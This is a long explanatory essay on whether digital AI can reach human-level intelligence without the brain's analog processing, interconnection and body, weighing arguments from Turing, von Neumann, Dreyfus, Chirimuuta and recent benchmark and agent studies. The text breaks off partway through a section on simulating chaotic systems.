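# Whether AI can reach human-level intelligence without the brain's analog processing, interconnection and body

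## What the claim says and where it came from

Today's artificial intelligence runs on digital computers, which represent everything, from a photograph to a proof, as strings of zeros and ones. In the human brain, billions of nerve cells instead exchange electrical and chemical signals that vary in strength, and they send signals back to earlier stages as well as forward. The brain also sits in a body that moves, touches things and gets hungry. Some scientists and philosophers think that because of these differences, a digital machine leaves out what makes the brain intelligent and so cannot equal human intelligence, let alone surpass it. The dispute is about as old as the digital computer. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid out the theory of such machines, was already answering one version of the claim in 1950.

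### The argument in steps

Critics rarely write the argument out in full. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence depends on three properties of the brain: analog processing, dense two-way interconnection and a body.
2. Digital AI lacks these properties.
3. Nothing else can do the work they do for intelligence.
4. So digital AI cannot have human-level intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow without step 3, the *necessity premise*. We can't tell what a machine can do just from the fact that it lacks something people rely on. For example, people multiply with remembered tables, fingers and scrap paper, but a pocket calculator uses none of these and multiplies better than anyone.

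Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because artificial networks have dense connections of a sort, and engineers can put one in a robot. The critics have to mean that digital AI lacks the brain's version of these things. They then have to explain why that version matters, which leads back to the necessity premise.

Each of the eight cases in the following sections bears on one or more of these steps. Discoveries about nerve cells mostly bear on what human intelligence depends on. The necessity premise is harder to settle, because that requires either a machine that does the same work without the brain property or a good argument that no machine could.

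### The terms

*Human-level intelligence* means performance on cognitive tasks that is as broad and as good as a person's, regardless of what produces it. Authors use different standards (one uses an average adult, another the best professional in every field), so a verdict means little unless the reader knows which standard it uses.

*Consciousness* is subjective experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of objections to the idea of conscious machines, gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as typical examples. A program that could identify any chocolate from a chemical readout would be good at a task, but whether it tasted anything would remain an open question. Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from people treating evidence about intelligence as if it settled the question of consciousness,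 or the reverse.

In *analog* computation, a physical quantity represents a number by varying with it. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, rises with the temperature. Pouring two measured volumes of water into one jug adds two numbers, and the water level gives the sum. *Digital* computation uses strings of discrete symbols, such as the "21" on an electronic thermometer, and the digits don't get bigger as the temperature rises. The philosopher Corey Maley, whom Campero and colleagues quote, says that an analog device represents a magnitude directly by another magnitude, while a digital device represents a number by its digits and each digit by some physical value, such as a voltage.

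The distinction between *continuous* and *discrete* is separate from the one between analog and digital. A ramp is continuous, since a person can stand at any height on it, and a staircase is discrete. An analog device can have discrete parts. An hourglass is analog because the level of sand stands for elapsed time, even though the sand falls in whole grains. Experts confused these ideas from the start. The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022) finds three senses of "digital" and "analog" in the record of a March 1950 conference on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Speakers used the words for discrete and continuous variables, for two kinds of computing machine, and for two ways of coding information. A nerve cell can be digital in one of these senses and analog in another, so "the brain is analog" can mean at least three different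 things.

*Simulating* a process means calculating its states, while *realising* it means undergoing the process itself. Whether simulation is enough depends on the process. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, but one that simulates a storm produces no rain. If intelligence is performance, it is like addition, because a simulated chess player that wins a game has really won it. Consciousness may be more like the storm, but that is a separate and open question.

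*Computational functionalism* is the view that having a mind depends on the computation carried out, not on the material. The same sorting program runs on two makes of laptop, and a functionalist thinks a mind could in principle move from neurons to chips in much the same way. As Campero and colleagues point out, a functionalist can still deny that digital machines could be conscious, by holding that the computation has to be analog. A brain can also be analog and still compute. Maley (2022) argues that almost any medium can support a genuine computing system, and takes seriously the view that brains are literally computers.

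### A neuron and an artificial unit

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals at its *synapses*, the junctions where the fibres of other neurons end. A signal arriving there usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, with a larger effect at a stronger synapse. These changes are graded, and they add up across the cell and over a few milliseconds. The cell fires a *spike* only if the total reaches a threshold. A spike is a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the cell's own fibre at full size. A stronger stimulus produces more spikes per second, not bigger ones. The input and the rate of spiking are therefore graded, while each spike is all-or-nothing. Learning, as far as anyone knows, works largely by changing the strength of synapses.

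The neural networks behind current AI are made of artificial units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ to xₙ by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line: y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A common choice of f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.3. If the second input rises to 6, the sum falls to −0.1 and the unit outputs 0. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of many layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights, which correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses. The output corresponds roughly to a neuron's firing rate, but nothing in the unit corresponds to individual spikes, their timing or the brain's chemistry.

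### Turing and von Neumann

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a gifted teenager, were the first to treat a neuron as a computing element, and they thought it was digital. They argued in 1943 that neurons are equivalent to logic gates, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it takes both to reach its threshold, and "or" if either is enough. If this were a complete description of neurons, the brain would be a digital machine, and the analog part of the claim would have no basis.

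The Brains Blog traces how Turing changed his mind about whether the brain is digital. In a 1947 lecture he implied that brains are digital computing machines, and in an unpublished 1948 report he called them probably continuous, though very similar to much discrete machinery. By *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he had decided that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine". He noted that a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. One might conclude from this that no discrete machine could mimic the nervous system's behaviour.

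His reply relies on the imitation game, the test proposed in that paper, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considers a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations by letting physical quantities vary continuously. When asked for the value of pi, it will print something close to 3.14, with an error that depends on the state of its parts. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will print, but it can pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

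Turing grants that the digital machine differs from the analyser and can't reproduce its particular answers. He denies only that the difference shows up in a test of performance. That counts against the necessity premise, at least for anyone who accepts performance as the measure. The argument's weakness is that whoever programs the imitation has to know roughly what the right answer is and how the analyser goes wrong. This is easy for pi, but nobody has the corresponding table for a person's answers to arbitrary questions, and the critics doubt that a digital machine could compute or learn one.

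John von Neumann, who had written the first design for a general-purpose electronic digital computer, approached the question through hardware. According to his wife's account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, Yale invited him in early 1955 to lecture the following spring. The manuscript he left became *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death.

He concluded that the nervous system looks digital at first but is actually a mix of digital and analog. A nerve pulse is either present or absent, so it can serve as a binary digit. But a neuron may have hundreds of synapses, and it may respond to where on the cell pulses arrive as well as to how many there are. Many processes also switch between digital and analog. For example, digital pulses make a muscle contract, which is an analog event, and receptors then sense the contraction and send new digital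 pulses.

Nerves carry magnitudes as pulse rates, usually between 50 and 200 a second, and von Neumann estimated that such a code is accurate to two or three decimal places. Computers of his day worked with ten or twelve, and needed them because errors grow in a long calculation. If 425 successive operations each enlarge an error by 5 per cent, the error grows about a billionfold. The brain therefore has to get its results in few steps rather than through long chains of arithmetic (he noted that the retina reorganises the image in three). It also uses a code in which losing one pulse hardly matters, whereas losing one digit can turn a number into nonsense.

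Von Neumann's account supports the critics' view of the brain but doesn't appear to support the necessity premise. If anything, the precision figure weakens their case, since about ten bits can hold a number accurate to three decimals. His discussion of interconnection helps them more. Neurons were ten thousand to a hundred thousand times slower than the electronics of the 1950s, and far smaller, so he expected large natural systems to do very many things at once and large artificial ones to do things in sequence. He warned that parallel and serial processing aren't always interchangeable. Some steps need the results of earlier ones, and doing a parallel job serially almost always takes extra memory. But his point concerns the resources needed, and those change. Machines now do a great deal in parallel.

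The Brains Blog defends another possibility, which Pitts had raised at the 1950 conference, that the brain is neither a digital nor an analog computer. Firing rates are graded, like the signals in an analog computer, but they consist of discrete spikes, so neural computation would be a third kind. If that's right, the critics should stop saying "analog" and say which features of this third kind are necessary for intelligence.

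### Dreyfus and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, turned such doubts into a full critique. *Alchemy and AI* (1965), which he wrote at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, compared the field to the attempt to make gold. *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972, with new editions in 1979 and 1992, and in between, in 1986, he and his brother Stuart published *Mind over Machine*. Their target was *symbolic AI*, the dominant approach of the time, in which a program reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that AI needed at least one of four assumptions, and that researchers were treating as axioms what were only hypotheses:

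- The biological assumption: the brain works in discrete operations, by some equivalent of on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption: the mind operates on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption: formal rules and symbols can express all knowledge.
- The ontological assumption: the world consists of independent facts, which independent symbols can represent.

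He challenged the biological assumption with evidence from neurology suggesting that the action and timing of nerve firing had analog components. He was right, but this did little to help his case. As the historian Daniel Crevier observes, few researchers still believed in on/off neurons by the early 1970s, and nobody argued the point. They could concede it without harming their own work, because a program can play chess whether or not the brain is digital.

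Dreyfus put more weight on skill. He distinguished *knowing-that*, the step-by-step reasoning people fall back on when a problem is hard or new, from *knowing-how*, which covers nearly everything else: recognising a face, driving to work, finding the right thing to say. A learner driver recites rules about when to change gear, while an experienced driver changes by the sound of the engine and may be unable to state the rule. Dreyfus argued that this immediate sense of what matters in a situation comes from our goals, our bodies and our culture. Because we don't hold it as symbols, he thought, symbols couldn't capture it, and a machine that had only symbols would lack it.

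Dreyfus got a lot right. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, and Dreyfus said that forecasts like this would fail. They did, and the world champion didn't lose a match to a computer until 1997. Hand-written rules never produced common sense. In the 1980s, researchers in robotics and neural networks came to agree with some of his views about symbols, and by 2007 he was declaring victory.

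Dreyfus was wrong about where the limits lay. *Alchemy and AI* suggested that the field would soon reach a point it could not pass, but the field kept advancing by a method his critique hardly addresses. Networks that learn from examples pick up much of the unspoken pattern recognition he described, including recognizing faces, without anyone writing down the rules, and they do it on ordinary digital hardware. A defender of Dreyfus might answer that such a network still consists entirely of formal rules, since each unit does exact arithmetic. But Turing had already distinguished rules of conduct, which are precepts such as "stop at a red light", from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body. Laws could govern everything a person does even if no list of rules covers everything the person should do. A trained network obeys exact laws of behaviour, namely its arithmetic,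 and may contain no rule of conduct that anyone could read off. So Dreyfus's argument works well against the idea that intelligence consists in following rules of conduct, but digital AI turned out not to depend on that idea.

The argument about the body survives. Perhaps only a creature with limbs and appetites can acquire the background sense of a situation. Turing had dismissed this idea in 1950. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and accepted that it would have no legs and possibly no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education requires only some means of two-way communication. But Keller learned language through her hands, so her example shows that a mind can do without sight and hearing, not that it can do without a body. Neither man had a machine on which to test the point, but researchers now have language models, which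 learn mainly from text.

### Present versions, weak and strong

The most careful current version of the claim comes from Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). Neuromorphic computing is the design of hardware that borrows features of nervous systems. Chirimuuta had already criticized the standard view of brains as computers in *The Details Might Just Matter*, a post about her book *The Brain Abstracted*, where she argues that this view gives neuroscientists license to leave out biological details. In the 2026 paper, she examines what it would take to put those details back.

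She defines medium independence by what is feasible in practice rather than what is possible in principle. A system's functionality is *practically medium independent* if there is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material and that is rich enough to account for all the capacities researchers have found in the system. Present artificial networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out, among much else, the chemistry on which learning in real neurons depends. A description that included every molecular interaction might be rich enough, but it would not be feasible to run.

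Chirimuuta argues that the brain's workings depend on the details of living cells because nervous systems evolved under severe limits on energy. (She cites about 17 watts for a human brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster.) Under those limits, she argues, evolution could not leave useful physical properties unused. An analog code uses more of these properties than a digital one. For example, a forearm used as a digital signal has two positions, up and down, and carries one bit. In an analog code, every angle that an observer can distinguish is a separate message, so sixteen angles carry four bits. But the analog code is more vulnerable to noise, since neighbouring angles are easy to confuse, and it depends on what an arm in particular can do. She concludes that human-like general AI won't arrive without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new inorganic kinds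 of computing.

She also says she is not arguing that the brain is an analog computer, so she shouldn't be cited in support of step 1 as it stands. Her version replaces "cannot" with "cannot at any realistic price", which makes it easier to defend and open to revision when prices change.

The argument is persuasive about brains, I think most readers will find, and much less so about machines.

Chirimuuta's richness condition requires a system to reproduce everything the brain has been found to do. Human-level intelligence in the sense used here requires only equal results on cognitive tasks, which a machine could achieve by a process quite unlike the brain's. Engineers can also use megawatts of power, whereas the brain evolved to run on a few watts. Chirimuuta grants that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail even a model of the brain can leave out, and she cites one drastically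 simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

Other present-day proponents make a bolder claim. In *The brain is not a computer*, Olkowski argues that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow and too bound up with the whole body for yes/no logic to capture. But her evidence is mostly about where feeling comes from. She draws on research that places the origin of consciousness in the brainstem, the oldest part of the brain, rather than in the cortex. Even if that research is right, a digital machine could still outperform people at law or physics.

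The scheme of Campero and colleagues helps to keep such versions apart. They built it for objections to digital consciousness, so it needs some care when the subject is intelligence. It sorts an objection first by level. An objection can concern what a system does (its mapping from inputs to outputs), the procedure by which it does it, or the physical stuff that carries the procedure out. Two programs that put the same list in order by different methods agree at the level of inputs and outputs and differ in procedure. The scheme then grades the objection by force:

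- Degree 1: consciousness depends on something other than computation, or on something in addition to it, but a digital machine might still have it.
- Degree 2: the right structure would be very hard to realise in a digital machine.
- Degree 3: no digital machine could realise it.

Campero and colleagues place the demand for analog processing at the level of procedure and give it degree 3. They classify objections about the body in several ways. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that the mind depends on a chaotic coupling of brain, body and environment that no computer can calculate, which is a degree 3 objection about inputs and outputs. The view that only self-maintaining living things have minds is a degree 1 objection at the physical level. Objections about interconnection also vary. The observation that brains work in parallel is a mild objection about procedure, at degree 1, while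 theories that tie consciousness to physical wiring are at degree 3. Chirimuuta's cost argument isn't among Campero and colleagues' fourteen examples, but it would fit at degree 2 on the physical level, beside the objections from biological complexity.

The levels matter differently when the scheme is applied to intelligence. If intelligence is performance, only inputs and outputs count directly. An objection about procedure or material has force only if it identifies something the machine can't do, or can't do with feasible resources. A critic can therefore consistently hold, at degree 3, that consciousness has to be analog and still expect digital machines to beat people at every test. The strong form of the necessity premise is true of intelligence only if people can do some cognitive task that no digital machine could. Campero and colleagues say that it remains to be seen whether brains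 compute anything that digital computers cannot. The weak form requires only that some task people can do would take a digital machine more resources than anyone could supply.

Criticisms of current programs, such as those by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, are weaker still. They become a degree 2 objection only if one infers that every digital approach will share the limits of current ones. Without that inference, they can serve as advice on what to build next on digital hardware.

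## The argument that language models already have human-level intelligence

The most direct way to refute the necessity premise would be to point to a digital machine that already matches people. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, claim that large language models already do. They make the case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and now also work through problems step by step. They run on ordinary digital chips and have no bodies. If they are as intelligent as people, human-level intelligence doesn't require working the way the brain does.

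### The case in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They don't think a sharp line separates having general intelligence from lacking it, so they argue from clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. The calculator lacks breadth, meaning ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. A system also needs depth, meaning strong performance in those areas.

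Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, lists what the four do not require: perfection, mastery of every field, human-like inner workings, or abilities beyond any person's. No individual is perfect or masters everything, so a test that demanded it would fail people too. Their bar is therefore a single person, not humanity's combined expertise. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

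- The Turing-test tier takes in basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier takes in gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier takes in revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the best current models reach the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. For the first tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

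The argument infers intelligence from this evidence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the observed behaviour. An examiner who wants to know whether a student understands calculus sets her problems and talks to her, and doesn't look inside her head. No single answer proves that she understands, but each good answer adds to the evidence. Chen and colleagues want machines to be judged by the same standard. They add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models.

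The four answer most objections by pointing out that people have the same faults. They compare the things models make up to the false memories that people confidently assert. They argue that needing enormous amounts of data doesn't make a model less intelligent, just as a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. Models act only when someone prompts them, but the four say the same would be true of an oracle that answered every question correctly, and we would call it intelligent. To the objection that language models lack a model of the world, they reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

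The chess reply is the weakest of these because it covers only skills that someone already has. Intelligence also seems to include learning new skills, where speed matters. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy news post that reproduces parts of the argument, Elisa Freschi objects that the disparity with children is too large to dismiss. She says that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model learns through sheer quantity. Chen and colleagues could accept this, since they don't require AI to work the way humans do, but they would still have to show that the slower method leaves no gap in what models can do.

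### Hawking, aliens and the missing body

Chen and colleagues attribute the view that general intelligence requires a body to anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio, or to a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that the ability to move is separable from general intelligence.

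Two commenters at Daily Nous criticized this reply. Daniel Story notices that the comment first defines AGI by the tasks a human can do, which would seem to include controlling a body, and then treats counting those tasks as bias. Will Conner thinks the reply misunderstands the demand for a body. People who make it think that general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. They don't usually insist that the body be human, and many of them are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. Conner points out that Hawking could meet this requirement, since he was not a brain in a vat.

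Hawking also did not fall ill until he was about 21, long after he had learned to walk, talk and handle things. His example has the same weakness as Turing's appeal to Helen Keller, because both concern people who had a body to learn with. The alien example is likewise of little help, because it shows only that we would call such a being intelligent, not that one could exist. A critic can agree that a disembodied oracle would be intelligent and still hold that nothing could develop that intelligence without a body.

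But the argument doesn't depend on Hawking or the alien, because a language model itself has no body. If it can do almost all of our cognitive tasks, it learned to do them without ever having moved or touched anything, though the people who wrote the text it learned from had. So much of the argument depends on how well models perform, and on whether performance is the right measure of intelligence.

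### Whether behaviour is enough

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison between people and models is uneven. We don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no alternative explanation that leaves out intelligence. We do have one for language models, because engineers built them and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain a model's output, so we needn't also assume that the model understands. He doesn't say that AGI is impossible, but he argues that establishing it would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

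The two cases do differ, but the known mechanism explains less than the letter suggests. Saying that a model predicts the next word describes what training rewarded, but not how the resulting network gets a new physics problem right. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four, says that researchers don't understand why they succeeded. And if neuroscientists could one day account for everything a mathematician writes by tracing her neurons, Vannacci's criterion would remove our grounds for saying that she understands mathematics. That can't be right, because explaining how she does mathematics wouldn't show that she doesn't understand it.

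A narrower remaining concern is that a model may have taken a good answer from the vast number of human answers it was trained on. Tests designed for people don't rule this out, which is a reason to test models on problems nobody has written about.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) distinguishes what intelligence in an AI would be from how we could detect it. He holds that behaviour is at most a sign of intelligence and not its essence, much as a fever is a sign of flu and not the illness itself.

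Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, argues that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this but thinks it is irrelevant to what the example shows. He told another commenter that no performance, however good, could persuade him on its own.

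He is right about the concept he has in mind, but it doesn't follow that language models resemble the table. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), someone who has reviewed the research cites studies in which researchers traced how these networks work and found mechanisms for continuing patterns the networks had never seen.

Feser and Maudlin are not discussing performance. If a machine could do all the cognitive work that people do, the brain's special properties would not be necessary for that work, whether or not we called the machine intelligent. Maudlin also doesn't think that intelligence requires living cells. He would find it much more plausible to infer intelligence from behaviour in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

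### Where to set the bar

Other critics object to the question itself. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a complicated grab bag of abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined this complaint by checking one claim against five families of definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It met only the definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on a profile of separate mental abilities, the efficiency of learning new skills, or Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which put the leading models at the first level. He found too little evidence to judge it against definitions based on replacing human labour. He chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources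 from 2024 and 2025, so the results are already somewhat dated.

The profile of abilities comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, whose co-authors include the AI critic Gary Marcus. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests and is based on a century of research into which test results correlate. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

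GPT-5's marks were very uneven, which its average doesn't show. Out of ten, it got 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for vision and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one learns from recent experience. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people, an extreme deficit in one ability usually impairs the whole, so it recalculates the total with averages that lower the score for weak spots by different amounts. GPT-5's zero takes ten points off the ordinary average, but it reduces a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten marks multiplied together) to zero.

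Definitions of intelligence can also include or exclude the body. Hendrycks and colleagues omit motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory domains from a sixteen-domain version of the model of human abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score, so a system with perfect marks for language, vision, reasoning and quantity but no ability to sense or move would get 0.5. Neither choice is evidence about whether a mind needs a body. Anyone who quotes such a score for or against the critics should state the weights used.

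The complaint about the question is fair, at least as an objection to a simple yes, but it gives less support to the premise that some property of the brain is necessary for intelligence. If that premise is true, machines without the property should lack particular abilities, and researchers can test for those one at a time.

### Games without instructions

An obvious test is whether a model can learn something new, since copied answers help little there. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of this kind, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of abstract turn-based games without instructions, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public took part in trials, and people can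 solve every game. The test also measures how many actions a player needs, compared with the median for people who completed the level.

Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

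The set-ups differ in their *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and so in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The provider's harness also preserved Astra's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed the record when it grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the lack of these two features explained the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the standard harness because it lost its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

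Many people therefore compared results from two different tests when they set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the standard harness.

A person playing a game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move, which favours comparing people with the higher score. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. A Leiter Reports commenter had asked what "it" refers to when we ask whether a language model is intelligent, and here the answer changes the score by 37 points. The choice matters less for the necessity premise, because both harnesses are digital software. The gap is mainly a warning to critics. Some of the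 low scores that seemed to show a missing mental ability came from a missing record of earlier thoughts, which ordinary programming could supply.

Astra, run in the provider's harness at the highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The result also bears on Conner's version of the argument that intelligence requires a body. He thought general intelligence needs feedback and adaptation, and Astra got feedback from the games and adapted to it. It also wrote compact notes on where things were and how they interacted, so it seems to have had a world model in the modest sense that Chen and colleagues require.

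These games, though, are small worlds with fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and ARC Prize says outright that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. Another commenter at Leiter Reports wanted to compare machines only with people who have the same energy and space to work with, and likened any other comparison to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that we have matched the birds. By ARC Prize's estimate, the electricity a player's brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for the whole set. The ratio means little because the second figure is a commercial price rather than an electricity bill, but the difference is in the direction Chirimuuta's account of the brain's economy would suggest. It doesn't support the claim that digital machines can't do the task at all.

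### Two rejected papers

Agents (language models that work on their own with tools such as a browser and a code editor) do much worse when nobody has fixed the goal in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

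Both recommended rejection, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents managed the engineering, where nearly all the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they lacked judgement. They started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

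Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, and none of the runs used Astra. Most well-educated adults couldn't write an acceptable machine-learning paper either, so the result is only weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' claim that models match an individual person. It is still a reason not to read their expert tier too generously, because winning an olympiad medal means solving problems that somebody else chose.

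Of all the evidence here, this best fits Hubert Dreyfus's view that a sense of what matters in a situation comes from having a body, goals and a culture. The agents had trouble telling what mattered, and their reviews gave fatal faults and numerous trivial ones similar weight. The way models are trained could also explain this. Developers can train a model hard on tasks where a program checks the answer, but no program reliably checks whether research is any good. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of quality could bring quick progress through further training, though they can't tell whether the AI reviewers were good judges or simply rejected everything. Dreyfus's explanation is wrong if training alone closes the gap, but it will look much more plausible if models improve at everything with a checkable answer and stay poor at judging what matters in research.

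### Whether the critique predicts the remaining gaps

Chen and colleagues' claim that language models already have human-level intelligence is therefore too simple, but the models' weaknesses are not the ones we would expect if the critics were right. If thinking required analog processing, models should struggle with mathematics and unfamiliar rules, but these are now among their strengths.

The score of zero for long-term memory reflects a real difference from people, whose synapses keep changing throughout life. In current models, the weights normally stay fixed after training. Digital hardware does not require this, since a program can change a weight at any time, but it is hard to add new knowledge without damaging the old. Chirimuuta's point about the chemistry of learning applies here better than the general appeal to analog signals, though the gap alone does not show that only chemistry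 can solve the problem.

Several other failures seem to involve knowledge that people seldom write down. In a thread on his blog, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges because they learn from published opinions, which often omit the decisive reasons. A commenter there describes models that draw a good possum but label its foot "ear", and he blames their lack of experience of the world. A computer-vision engineer replies that developers had mostly added separately trained vision components to language models, and expects the fault to disappear within one to three years. Both explanations are consistent with the labeling error, but only the commenter's gives a reason to think a body might matter, and even then a camera might provide enough experience.

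Critics have the most evidence on learning from a little hands-on practice. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of driving. Its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while language models have been trained on every book on the subject and still can't drive. Someone who thinks we learn through our bodies would predict this. Driverless taxis, which run on digital computers, do carry passengers, but they needed vastly more practice than a teenager does. However, the teenager starts with an evolved brain and sixteen years of moving about, so most of her training came before the 50 hours.

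## Whether a digital computer can reproduce a continuous system

Some critics look for a limit that no AI model could overcome, because a later model can improve on a low test score. One proposed limit is numerical precision. A digital computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits, whereas a voltage in the brain can vary continuously. In some systems, the missing digits eventually make a large difference.

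In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) casts doubt on digital minds. He writes that brains are full of feedback and chaos, and that in a chaotic system a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one later. Edward Lorenz ran into this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation from rounded figures on a printout and got quite different weather. Highfield then describes a chaotic rule that fits on one line and that digital computers still get wrong. He argues that if they can't reproduce something this simple, we shouldn't assume that they can reproduce a mind.

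He is writing mostly about consciousness, and his argument applies if consciousness depends on faithfully reproducing a living brain's dynamics. But if intelligence depended on those dynamics, the same argument would support the necessity premise.

### A number that runs out of digits

The rule is the *Bernoulli map*. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by a constant β, drop the whole part, and repeat:

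xₙ₊₁ = βxₙ mod 1

If β is 2 and the starting value is 0.6875, doubling gives 1.375, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.375. Repeating these steps gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and every later value is 0.

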